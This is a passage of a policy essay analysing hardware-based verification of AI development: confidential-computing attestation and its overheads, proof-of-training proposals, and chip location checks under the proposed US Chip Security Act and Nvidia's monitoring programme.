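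If developers still leave confidential computing switched off, it is more likely because they find it too burdensome or not useful enough than because they fear adopting it alone. Chip makers and developers have built only parts of training verification, so that fear could still matter there.

### How a chip proves its state

Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out much of the H100's procedure by intercepting messages between Nvidia's software and the chip. The customer's software runs in a protected environment on the server called a confidential virtual machine. The chip then proves its state in five steps:

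1. When the chip starts, it checks that Nvidia has signed its firmware, and it stores digital fingerprints of the firmware and of important settings.
2. The driver in the virtual machine agrees on secret keys with the chip, so that someone who controls the server cannot read or alter the data passing between them.
3. The driver asks for a report. The chip signs the stored fingerprints with a key that traces back to the identity key Nvidia burned into it.
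4. A verifier checks the signature and asks Nvidia whether it has revoked the chip. As NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* explains, the verifier also compares the fingerprints with the correct values that Nvidia publishes. It can be a program in the virtual machine or an online service.
5. If everything matches, the customer lets the chip start work. Nvidia's online service also issues a signed token, which an outsider can check.

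The AI chip's attestation report shows that the chip is genuine, runs the right firmware and is in confidential mode. The central processor provides evidence about the customer's program by signing a fingerprint of the software that the virtual machine loaded at launch. Intel runs a separate verifier for this evidence. An outsider who wants to know what a developer trained needs both reports and the developer's explanation of the fingerprint.

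Nvidia makes the keys, signs the firmware, publishes the correct values and runs one of the verifiers. Gu and colleagues found the system hard for outsiders to inspect because most of it is closed. It also doesn't protect against sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe the connections inside. A cloud customer can probably accept that, since its main worry is the cloud company's software and staff. In training verification, however, the suspect may own the chips for years and have a laboratory to open them in.

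### What the protection costs

Confidential mode barely slows the arithmetic. The slowdown comes from encrypting data that moves between the central processor and the AI chip, and between AI chips. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured it by running the same models on the same server with the mode on and off. The server had eight B200 chips from the Blackwell generation, which followed the H100's.

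When a large model answered users' requests with well-tuned software, confidential mode reduced its output by about 3% on eight chips and 1.5% on four. With standard software, a smaller model on a single chip lost 35–39%. Each instruction from the processor to the chip takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode, and each step of text may need nearly 200 instructions. Developers can avoid most of this delay by bundling the instructions into one, and they can also move the copying of finished text to a background task. With both fixes, the loss on a single chip fell below 1%.

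Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, found larger losses of 13–27% on the newer B300. Changing one software setting recovered 57% of the loss in their main test. The same serving software lost about 10% on a slower Blackwell card and about 26% on the B300, because faster chips spend a larger share of their time waiting for the encrypted link. Unless the link improves, the percentage lost to confidential mode will grow with each generation. Most of their B300 figures come from single runs. Both pairs of researchers work for companies in the confidential computing business, so they have a reason to show that the losses are fixable, but they agree on the cause.

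Training is harder to protect without slowing it down much, because the chips constantly exchange results. An earlier study, *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025), had to emulate the encryption between chips and found that this encryption created a bottleneck. On H100 and H200 servers, Nvidia offers a mode that protects eight chips together but leaves the links between them unencrypted for speed. Blackwell can encrypt those links, and Asad and Grunseid measured how this affects training.

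| Model in training | Time per step, mode off | Time per step, mode on | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion parameters, 16-bit arithmetic | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| 41 billion parameters, 8-bit arithmetic | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| About 43 billion parameters, mixture of experts | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

The 8-bit result is awkward because 8-bit arithmetic is the feature that chip makers and developers adopted together most readily. But in this test, 8-bit training was slightly slower than 16-bit training even without encryption, so encryption might slow a better-tuned run less.

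If the mode took up 10% of the $2.5 billion example cluster, the developer would lose capacity worth $250 million. That loss reduces what the developer gains from joint adoption, but it is not a stranded cost, because the developer can switch the mode off again. A developer that values the protection at less than $250 million would do better without it, whatever Nvidia builds, so the game would not be a Stag Hunt.

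The largest training runs would probably lose more than 10%. Asad and Grunseid trained on a single server, whereas a frontier run connects thousands. Confidential mode blocks direct transfers between an AI chip and the network card, so data has to go through the central processor over the encrypted link. Yin and Wang measured that link at about a fifth of its normal speed on the B300. A new standard called TDISP would let a chip and a network card exchange protected data directly, but the systems in these tests did not support it.

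Two other gaps matter more to an inspector than to a cloud customer. In a B300 server, Yin and Wang could not get signed evidence about the software that configures the switches between chips, so an inspector would have to trust the operator about how the chips were connected. On the H100 as sold, a developer also cannot protect its model with confidential mode and use the chip's performance counters at the same time. Nvidia turns the counters off in that mode because an attacker could use them to infer what the chip is processing. Some proposals would adapt these counters to measure training.

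### Who uses it

Private inference is the clearest use. Meta built WhatsApp's Private Processing so that an AI model could summarise messages without Meta being able to read them, and Google built Private AI Compute for similar features on its phones. The same protection lets a company run a model on someone else's server without revealing the weights to the server's owner. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports that Google Cloud rents out confidential virtual machines with H100s. The paper tested two open models on a cloud machine of this kind to help operators decide how much spare capacity to reserve.

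The main AI services, however, had gaps when Ansari checked four providers' documentation in May for the September 2026 taxonomy of ways to govern finished models. Google sells confidential machines and an attestation service, but customers who use Gemini through Vertex AI get no signed proof of how their requests were processed. Amazon sells protected environments for central processors but does not offer them through Bedrock, its service for running AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic documented no confidential inference. Ansari expects all four could comply with a legal requirement within two or three years, and attributes the gaps to product decisions, not missing technology.

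All four providers count the text each customer sends and receives, because they charge for it. Ansari found that providers had generally built the tools they needed to bill and control customers, but customers get far fewer tools for checking the provider. None of the three providers that Ansari examined most closely offers a hardware-backed certificate for individual answers.

Google's case counts against coordination failure as an explanation, because Google designs chips, trains models and runs the service, so it has no partner to wait for. It may instead see too little demand from business customers to justify the work.

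A small coordination problem remains in the software. A customer who tries confidential mode with standard serving software may lose a third of the software's output and give up, so its maintainers hear from few users who need the fixes. This resembles a Stag Hunt, but with low stakes, since one of Yin and Wang's fixes took only 30 lines of code. A single interested cloud company could pay for that without a promise from anyone else.

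### What training verification still needs

In an April 2026 taxonomy of 20 hardware mechanisms, Ansari found that the ones most useful for treaties were the least mature. Billing records, power monitoring and physical inspection are ready now. Ansari rates on-chip metering, proof of training and enforcement built into chips as needing research, meaning they are plausible but lack working prototypes. Confidential computing can now cover several chips, at least within one server, so Ansari's statement that it cannot is out of date. The low rating for attesting whole training runs still looks right, because those runs use many servers.

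Proof of training would work by sampling. In a method Jia and colleagues proposed, the developer saves the model's weights at intervals and records which data it used in between. An inspector reruns some of these segments and checks that each ends with roughly the saved weights. If a developer had faked 5% of the segments, rerunning 60 random ones would catch at least one fake about 95% of the time. The match is only approximate because chips round numbers differently when the order of operations changes, so some cheating could go undetected. Rerunning also exposes the data and weights, so Shavit suggested using a neutral cluster that both sides trust. Someone other than the chip maker and the developer would probably have to pay for it.

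The table shows what each firm would have to supply for different kinds of proof.

| What to prove | Chip maker's part | Developer's part | State of the technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which code and data went into the run | Protected keys and signed reports | Complete logs that match the signatures | Parts on sale, but weak against the chips' owner |
| How much computation it used | Counters that the owner cannot alter | Declarations that tie the work to one model | Needs research |
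| That the run happened as described | Firmware that records fingerprints of the weights | Saved weights, data order and a repeatable program | Needs research |
| That the model in use is the one tested | A protected environment large enough for the model | Testing and serving the model inside it | One to four years away |

The last estimate comes from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which describes the problem as solved in principle but leaves open whether existing chips are secure enough.

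Proof about one training run also does not show what the developer trained elsewhere. Aarne and Petrie point out that if a data centre's operator can account for nearly all of its significant work, an inspector can infer that the data centre did not host a large forbidden run. This benefit therefore comes only once verification covers nearly all the work. A developer that verifies half its chips pays about half the cost but still cannot show that it did nothing forbidden on the other half.

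They also suggest that if special chips are scarce, developers could start more cheaply by using them only to test finished models. Asad and Grunseid measured 183 gigabytes of usable memory on each B200, so an eight-chip server has almost 1,500 gigabytes, enough for a model with a trillion 8-bit weights. When the model runs on one server, the slowdown hardly matters and the block on transfers between servers has no effect.

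More ambitious hardware has received little funding. According to *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, two philanthropic funders gave about $4 million in November 2024 to projects on FlexHEG, which puts a separate rule-checking processor in a tamper-resistant case. One team demonstrated an early prototype that month, and the British research agency ARIA has also supported the work. But the article found no active FlexHEG projects, which it attributes to high costs and the lack of revenue. For comparison, CHERI received £70 million of public money and still has few commercial chips. Two start-ups are working on the physical weakness that Nvidia's protection doesn't cover. Tamper Sec is developing defences that operators can add to existing servers, and Earendil is working on hardware that destroys itself when tampered with.

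### What developers say they want

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They asked the US government to back international work on technical and institutional tools for slowing down automated AI development if that became necessary. Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* explains that such tools would have to include verification, because companies and countries would slow down together only if each could check on the others.

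OpenAI responded that it hoped to contribute to government-led work on these tools, in a statement reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. A company that never intended to use a verification chip could make the same statement, as with the promise in Aumann's game.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in June 2026 that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had so far concentrated on transparency laws, export controls on chips and data about AI's effects on jobs, and that these were not enough. None of these involves using chips to prove how a developer trained its models.

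Developers have been more specific about protecting their own property. In *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024), OpenAI called for AI chips that could attest to their identity and for weights that stay encrypted until they reach the chip. This call is more believable than general support for verification because the protection would benefit OpenAI itself.

Spending would be better evidence than any of these statements. A developer could order in advance chips that have protected metering, or accept a stated slowdown in a supply contract. OpenAI can also act on its 2024 request without persuading Nvidia, because it is designing chips with Broadcom. Which security functions those chips include, and whether OpenAI turns them on for training, will show how much it values them.

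### Forecasts of adoption

*Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* gives probabilities for several routes to adoption. "Tamper-evident" hardware shows on inspection that someone has interfered with it, and "tamper-proof" hardware is meant to withstand interference.

| Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The United States requires location verification for exported chips | Before 2028 | 50% |
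| The European Union requires hardware-enabled mechanisms for some AI | Before 2029 | 25% |
| Allied countries coordinate on tamper-evident or tamper-proof hardware | By 2030 | 35% |
| The United States and China sign an AI treaty that uses such mechanisms | By 2030 | 15% |
| Fully tamper-evident or tamper-proof AI hardware goes on sale | Before 2030 | 50% |
| The same, if governments neither require it nor coordinate on it | Before 2030 | 15% |

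These are estimates by one forecaster, who admits that they rest largely on intuition. They mostly concern laws and products, so developers might not use the hardware to verify training even if the estimates prove accurate. The forecaster expects government action to matter much more than commercial demand, as the drop from 50% to 15% in the last two rows shows. If tamper-evident hardware is available by 2029, the forecaster raises the chance of a US–China treaty by 2030 to about 30%. Governments may therefore face their own version of the waiting problem, in which a treaty depends on having the hardware, but the hardware won't be built without the prospect of a treaty.

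The article puts wide use of fully tamper-proof hardware at about 2032 to 2037 at the earliest, even with ample funding and help from chip makers. Ansari's April taxonomy cites a somewhat shorter estimate for on-chip metering, with 18 months to four years to develop it and another four years for the chips to spread. Ansari worries that advanced chip manufacturing may no longer be concentrated in a few companies by then, which would make a common requirement harder to enforce.

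### Four explanations for the gap

Immature technology explains much of the gap in training verification. Few developers would send a frontier run's traffic through a link at a fifth of its normal speed. If this is the main obstacle, large developers would probably start training in confidential mode soon after TDISP removes the bottleneck, without any new law or contract. But technology can also stay immature because nobody expects to sell it, in which case better engineering would not fix the underlying lack of demand.

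If the problem is coordination, a firm that makes both chips and models should adopt training verification first. Google could produce signed training records for Gemini without asking another company to do anything. If it did and Nvidia's customers did not, that would suggest that doubts about each other were holding separate firms back. If Google does not produce these records even once the technology works, the benefit is probably too small. A contract could also test whether coordination is the problem. If a developer's promise to use training records were enough to get Nvidia to build the hardware, with no subsidy or legal requirement, then the two firms had only been waiting for each other.

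The lack of a customer for the proof seems at least as important. WhatsApp and Google's phone business have users who care about the privacy of their messages. Training verification mostly benefits rival developers, governments and the public, and none of them currently pays for it the way cloud customers pay for confidential computing. If insurers or large business customers began to pay more for models with verified training, and developers responded by providing it, that would show that a lack of private demand had been the obstacle.

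A regulator could also be the customer for hardware evidence, but under current rules developers have little reason to pay for it if a written figure already satisfies the regulator. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that rules in the European Union, the United States and China include self-reporting, but says this does not replace external verification. Ansari likewise found that the European, American and British approaches relied on developers' own figures for training computation, with no independent technical check.

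A regulator could test this explanation by offering to accept a signed record of a safety evaluation in place of part of an audit. The evaluation could run on one server with chips already on sale. If developers accepted, the lack of legal recognition would have been a real obstacle. If they refused, neither the slowdown nor the missing network hardware could explain the refusal, and the regulator would have to ask whether they objected to the chips' security or to being checked.

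## Location verification and the pressure of law

Location verification differs from training verification in that a government wants the evidence and has threatened to require it by law. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before anyone uses it. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. At $25,000 each, they would be worth over $11 billion.

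In May 2025, members of Congress proposed requiring chip makers to check where their exports end up. Nvidia spent the following months reassuring foreign buyers that its chips contained no hidden controls. Eighteen months after the proposal, Nvidia told some foreign customers that they would have to accept location checks.

### From a bill to a condition of sale

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in the Senate, and eight representatives from both parties introduced it in the House on 15 May, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says the original version would require the most powerful chips to have "chip security mechanisms", such as regular check-ins with a server, before export. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence that someone had diverted a chip or tampered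 with it.

Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who had designed chips, argued that Nvidia's chips already contained much of the necessary technology. Independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. Foster also wanted rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, which the Act does not require. Caro (2026) recalls in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in the same month that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion".

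China reacted to the American proposals for tracking chips before Congress had voted on them. In July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, cited the proposals when it summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market, had backdoors. Nvidia denied that it did and published its "No backdoors" statement in August. Nvidia might now face an American requirement to include tracking and Chinese punishment for including it, whether or not any customer ever used the feature.

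Congress did not act that year. Representative Bill Huizenga drafted an amendment to attach the Act to the previous year's defence bill (US House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*), but it did not become law. In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software for data-centre operators, now called Fleet Intelligence, which became generally available in May 2026. The tool monitors chip performance across sites and can indicate which country the chips are in. Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026).

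The Semiconductor Industry Association publicly doubted in March 2026 that tracking was feasible, while Foster said in November that Nvidia's staff had privately told him it was. Fleet Intelligence makes his account more believable, but customers choose to install it, and such a tool is easier to build than one that has to work on customers who try to avoid being tracked.

In November 2026 Nvidia began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners, according to a report relayed in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November it extended the requirement to all neoclouds outside the United States. Nvidia said the monitoring tool would verify the identity and location of its products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export control agency in the US Commerce Department,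 according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

凤凰网's *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026) points out that Nvidia did not say in its announcement whether the rule covers equipment its customers already have. It also notes that Fleet Intelligence is neither a satellite tracker in the chip nor a remote off-switch. Nvidia said it would keep visiting customers' sites to check that its chips were still there.

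Three days later Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it."

### The Act in the defence bill

The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, endorsed the chip measures on the day of the hearing. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) describes this as his first signal of support. By then, lawmakers had moved the Act into negotiations over the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

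The negotiated text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (US House of Representatives, 2026) is dated 8 December. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the text runs to more than 4,000 pages and includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (Techkoll, 2026) names the Chip Security Act as one of three chip bills in the text. The House Rules Committee was due to take up the defense bill on 9 December, and the full House could vote that week. Both chambers still had to pass it, and the president had to sign it.

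*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main provisions of the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which give an idea of how demanding the law might be. Within a year of enactment, Commerce would have to require a security mechanism on covered chips that are exported or moved within a foreign country. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and "periodic on-site audits" would count. It would have to show reliably whether someone had illegally diverted the chip, but only "to the maximum extent practicable" and with techniques feasible at the time. Negotiators may have changed these terms. A former White House official told Shepardson and Freifeld that negotiators had softened another of the chip bills.

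This flexibility gives a chip maker some influence over what the law requires in practice. If Commerce accepts Fleet Intelligence as sufficient, Nvidia will have little left to build. But the tool already covers more than 100,000 chips, which makes it difficult for the industry to argue that tracking is infeasible.

Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so an operator who knows the date could move chips before the inspector arrives. Commerce could fix this by requiring short-notice visits. Rehman also thinks the deadlines are too long and notes that the May 2025 version had shorter ones.

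Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate and to prove they have one before connecting. This would amount to on-chip licensing and bring back the control over chip startup that he wanted in 2025.

### How a ping check works

Satellite navigation doesn't work well for verifying a chip's location because, according to Transformer, the signals are too weak to get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake. A ping check instead times the chip's signed reply to a challenge from a trusted "landmark" server. Suppose an exporter has sold a chip to a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and the server is in Singapore. A reply within 10 milliseconds would show that the chip isn't in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 kilometres from Singapore.

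A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least about 17 milliseconds to reply, or about 26 over optical fibre. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner, so a fast reply rules out diversion to China. A slow reply only gives an inspector a reason to investigate, because a reply from Johor could also take 30 milliseconds on a congested network.

Voltgrid News, citing CSET, reports that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. Central Singapore is closer than that to Johor Bahru, so a check might not show which side of the border a chip was on. This margin of error hardly matters for detecting shipments to China, but it does matter if a chip moves to another data centre in the same city.

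The check also fails if someone copies the chip's key and uses it to answer from a computer near Singapore. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by measurable physical characteristics instead of a key. Their method recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests. Even without fingerprinting, giving every chip its own key would force a smuggler to break into each chip separately, which would make large shipments more expensive to hide.

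### What CSET recommends

CSET's September 2026 report judges methods of locating chips by whether they are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only ping checks and physical inspections meet all four criteria. Inspections by video or mail, inventory software and other methods all fall short on security. The report concludes that location verification would help enforcement but has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention.

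The estimated number of landmark servers ranges from 39 to 500, according to R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2*. At the IAPS figure of $25,000 a year each, 39 servers would cost about $1 million a year. This excludes the cost of changing the chips' firmware, running the reporting system and following up on alerts.

CSET expects location checks to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, and recommends following up the leads with physical inspections. A hypothetical example shows why the two work well together. Suppose that out of 100,000 exported chips, smugglers have taken 2,000 to China and keep them offline. Another 5,000 don't respond to the checks because they are broken, in storage or in a facility that is kept off the internet. An inspector who looked for chips at random would find 2% of them missing, while one who looked only for the unresponsive chips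 would find 29% missing. But most unresponsive chips would not have been smuggled, so a government that treated a failure to respond as proof of smuggling would mostly punish honest operators.

The report also recommends a period in which companies can use any method that meets the criteria, so industry can test the alternatives before BIS decides whether to require one. A single body should know where each chip is supposed to be and report when it isn't there, even if the chip has changed hands several times. That body could be BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party. Otherwise the duty could pass from one reseller to the next until it reached a smuggler.

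CSET wants BIS to certify the independent body that runs the servers. Nvidia would have a conflict of interest if it ran them, because buyers have already paid Nvidia for a chip by the time anyone diverts it, and Nvidia could lose a customer by reporting the diversion. Caro argues that Nvidia built its business so that it never had to ask where its chips ended up.

Fleet Intelligence uses information from the servers as well as delay measurements, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Whether it would satisfy CSET's security criterion depends on how much of that information a dishonest operator could alter. CSET recommended putting the signing function in firmware as a compromise, because software is the cheapest option but the least secure, and new hardware can't help with chips already in use.

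### The objections

Critics of tracking argue that it could give officials false confidence, partly because a location check doesn't show who is using a chip. Crawford notes that some Chinese companies can rent American computing power from data centres abroad without taking delivery of any chips. Every chip in such a data centre would pass the check. Commerce announced a separate rule on remote access on 16 November, and the defence bill would make the department require licences for such access. Officials would need both the tracking and remote access rules, because a ban on renting to Chinese companies doesn't stop anyone from shipping them the hardware.

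Nvidia's requirement has a narrower gap, which is that it covers only the neoclouds Nvidia knows about. A smuggler may get chips from a reseller long before they reach any cloud company. Honest operators have the least reason to refuse the tool, so checks on them find few smuggled chips directly. The checks help mainly by reducing the number of chips that are unaccounted for.

R Street objects that tracking could make the chips less secure. It argues that adding a communication path to the trusted execution environment would defeat the environment's purpose, and that the landmark servers would give attackers a route to every tracked chip. The claim about the communication path seems too strong. The H100 already produces signed reports of its state for outside verifiers, and software on its server passes them on. A reply to a ping could travel the same way without giving anyone access to protected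 memory. But firmware that signs locations would be new code close to important keys, and a mistake in it could endanger the models that the environment protects.

R Street also warns that attackers could overload the landmark servers or interfere with the delays. Such attacks could stop the system from checking locations for a while, but customers' chips would keep working unless they were shut down for failing to report. Foster's planned licensing bill would make this risk more serious, because a chip that could not reach the licensing system might be unable to start work.

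Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that the proposal to track chips doesn't match how companies build, deploy and move them. Supporters at the Center for AI Safety reply that the Act does not prescribe a technology and would allow on-site audits for data centres that stay off the internet. This reply answers the technical objection but weakens the claim that tracking is cheap, since audits need staff and travel.

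Lost trust abroad is harder to measure. Nvidia's rule applies only to neoclouds outside the United States, so a cloud company in Indonesia has to accept monitoring that its American competitors do not. Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*, citing NBC News, reports that six companies that track shipments of sensitive technology told Congress the Act would make American chip companies more competitive. These six companies could gain business from the law, so their support is weak evidence. A law would apply to all American exporters, so a wary buyer could not avoid tracking by switching from Nvidia to AMD, though it could still choose a Chinese supplier.

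Villasenor told Marketplace that making American AI harder to obtain increases China's incentive to invest in local technology. Export controls already create most of that incentive, and the defence bill would ban sales of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. Beijing has also held back imports of H200s that Washington was willing to allow. Tracking would add to the incentive to buy local chips, because a Chinese company that could no longer buy smuggled ones would have more reason to order from Huawei. Supporters of tracking have to argue that delaying Chinese AI is worth the extra business for Nvidia's Chinese competitors.

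### Why this was not a Stag Hunt

The prediction of failure assumes that a chip maker holds back because it fears building a feature nobody will use. Nvidia had other reasons to hesitate about location tracking. It already had much of the technology, so it risked little engineering money, but it stood to lose the confidence of foreign buyers, and perhaps access to the Chinese market, even if every operator installed the tool.

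The months when installation was voluntary come closest to showing what operators would do unprompted. Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 chips by the end of November 2026, roughly as many as a leading developer used to train a single model in 2025. Some operators may have joined to keep their partner status rather than because they wanted the tool. Operators did adopt it voluntarily, but on a small scale compared with the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong alone.

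The timing suggests that political pressure persuaded Nvidia to go further. The requirement came three days before the Senate hearing and eight days before the defence bill's text appeared. On the same day, the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, said the bill should include restrictions to keep advanced American technology from China. But Nvidia also had to comply with the new remote-access rule, and Congress was investigating how the company's chips reached China. Nvidia might have tightened its checks for those reasons even if nobody had proposed the Chip Security Act.

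The threat of a strict law works without any trust between the firms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the law would cost the chip maker 100 and its own tool would cost 5. If acting first lowers the chance of the law from 60% to 50%, it saves 10 on average, which is more than the tool costs. If the chance was only 4% to begin with, acting first saves at most 4, and the chip maker does better to wait. This fits Nvidia's move from an optional tool in 2025, when the Act had stalled, to a requirement in late 2026, when the Act was likely to pass.

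The operators had little choice once Nvidia decided, because other customers would readily take a neocloud's share of Nvidia's chips. Nvidia could make cooperation a condition of doing business, so it did not have to guess whether operators would cooperate.

Signed training records would put it in a much weaker position.

| | Location checks | Signed training records |
|---|---|---|
| Who must cooperate with the chip maker | Data-centre operators | Model developers |
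| What they have to do | Install software and let the chips connect | Keep complete logs and explain them |
| How easily the chip maker can notice a refusal | Fairly easily, because the chips stop reporting | With difficulty, because signatures look normal without the logs |
| Alternatives to Nvidia | Few for most neoclouds | Google's and Amazon's chips, or the developer's own |
| Legal pressure | A bill close to passing | No comparable requirement |

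A law could force Nvidia to add the signing hardware to every chip, just as the threat of one seems to have changed its position on location verification. The developers would still have to keep the logs. If Nvidia made this a condition of sale, small developers might agree, but the largest could move some of their training to other chips. Someone would also have to inspect the logs, and inspecting a training log exposes more secrets than checking the location of a building.
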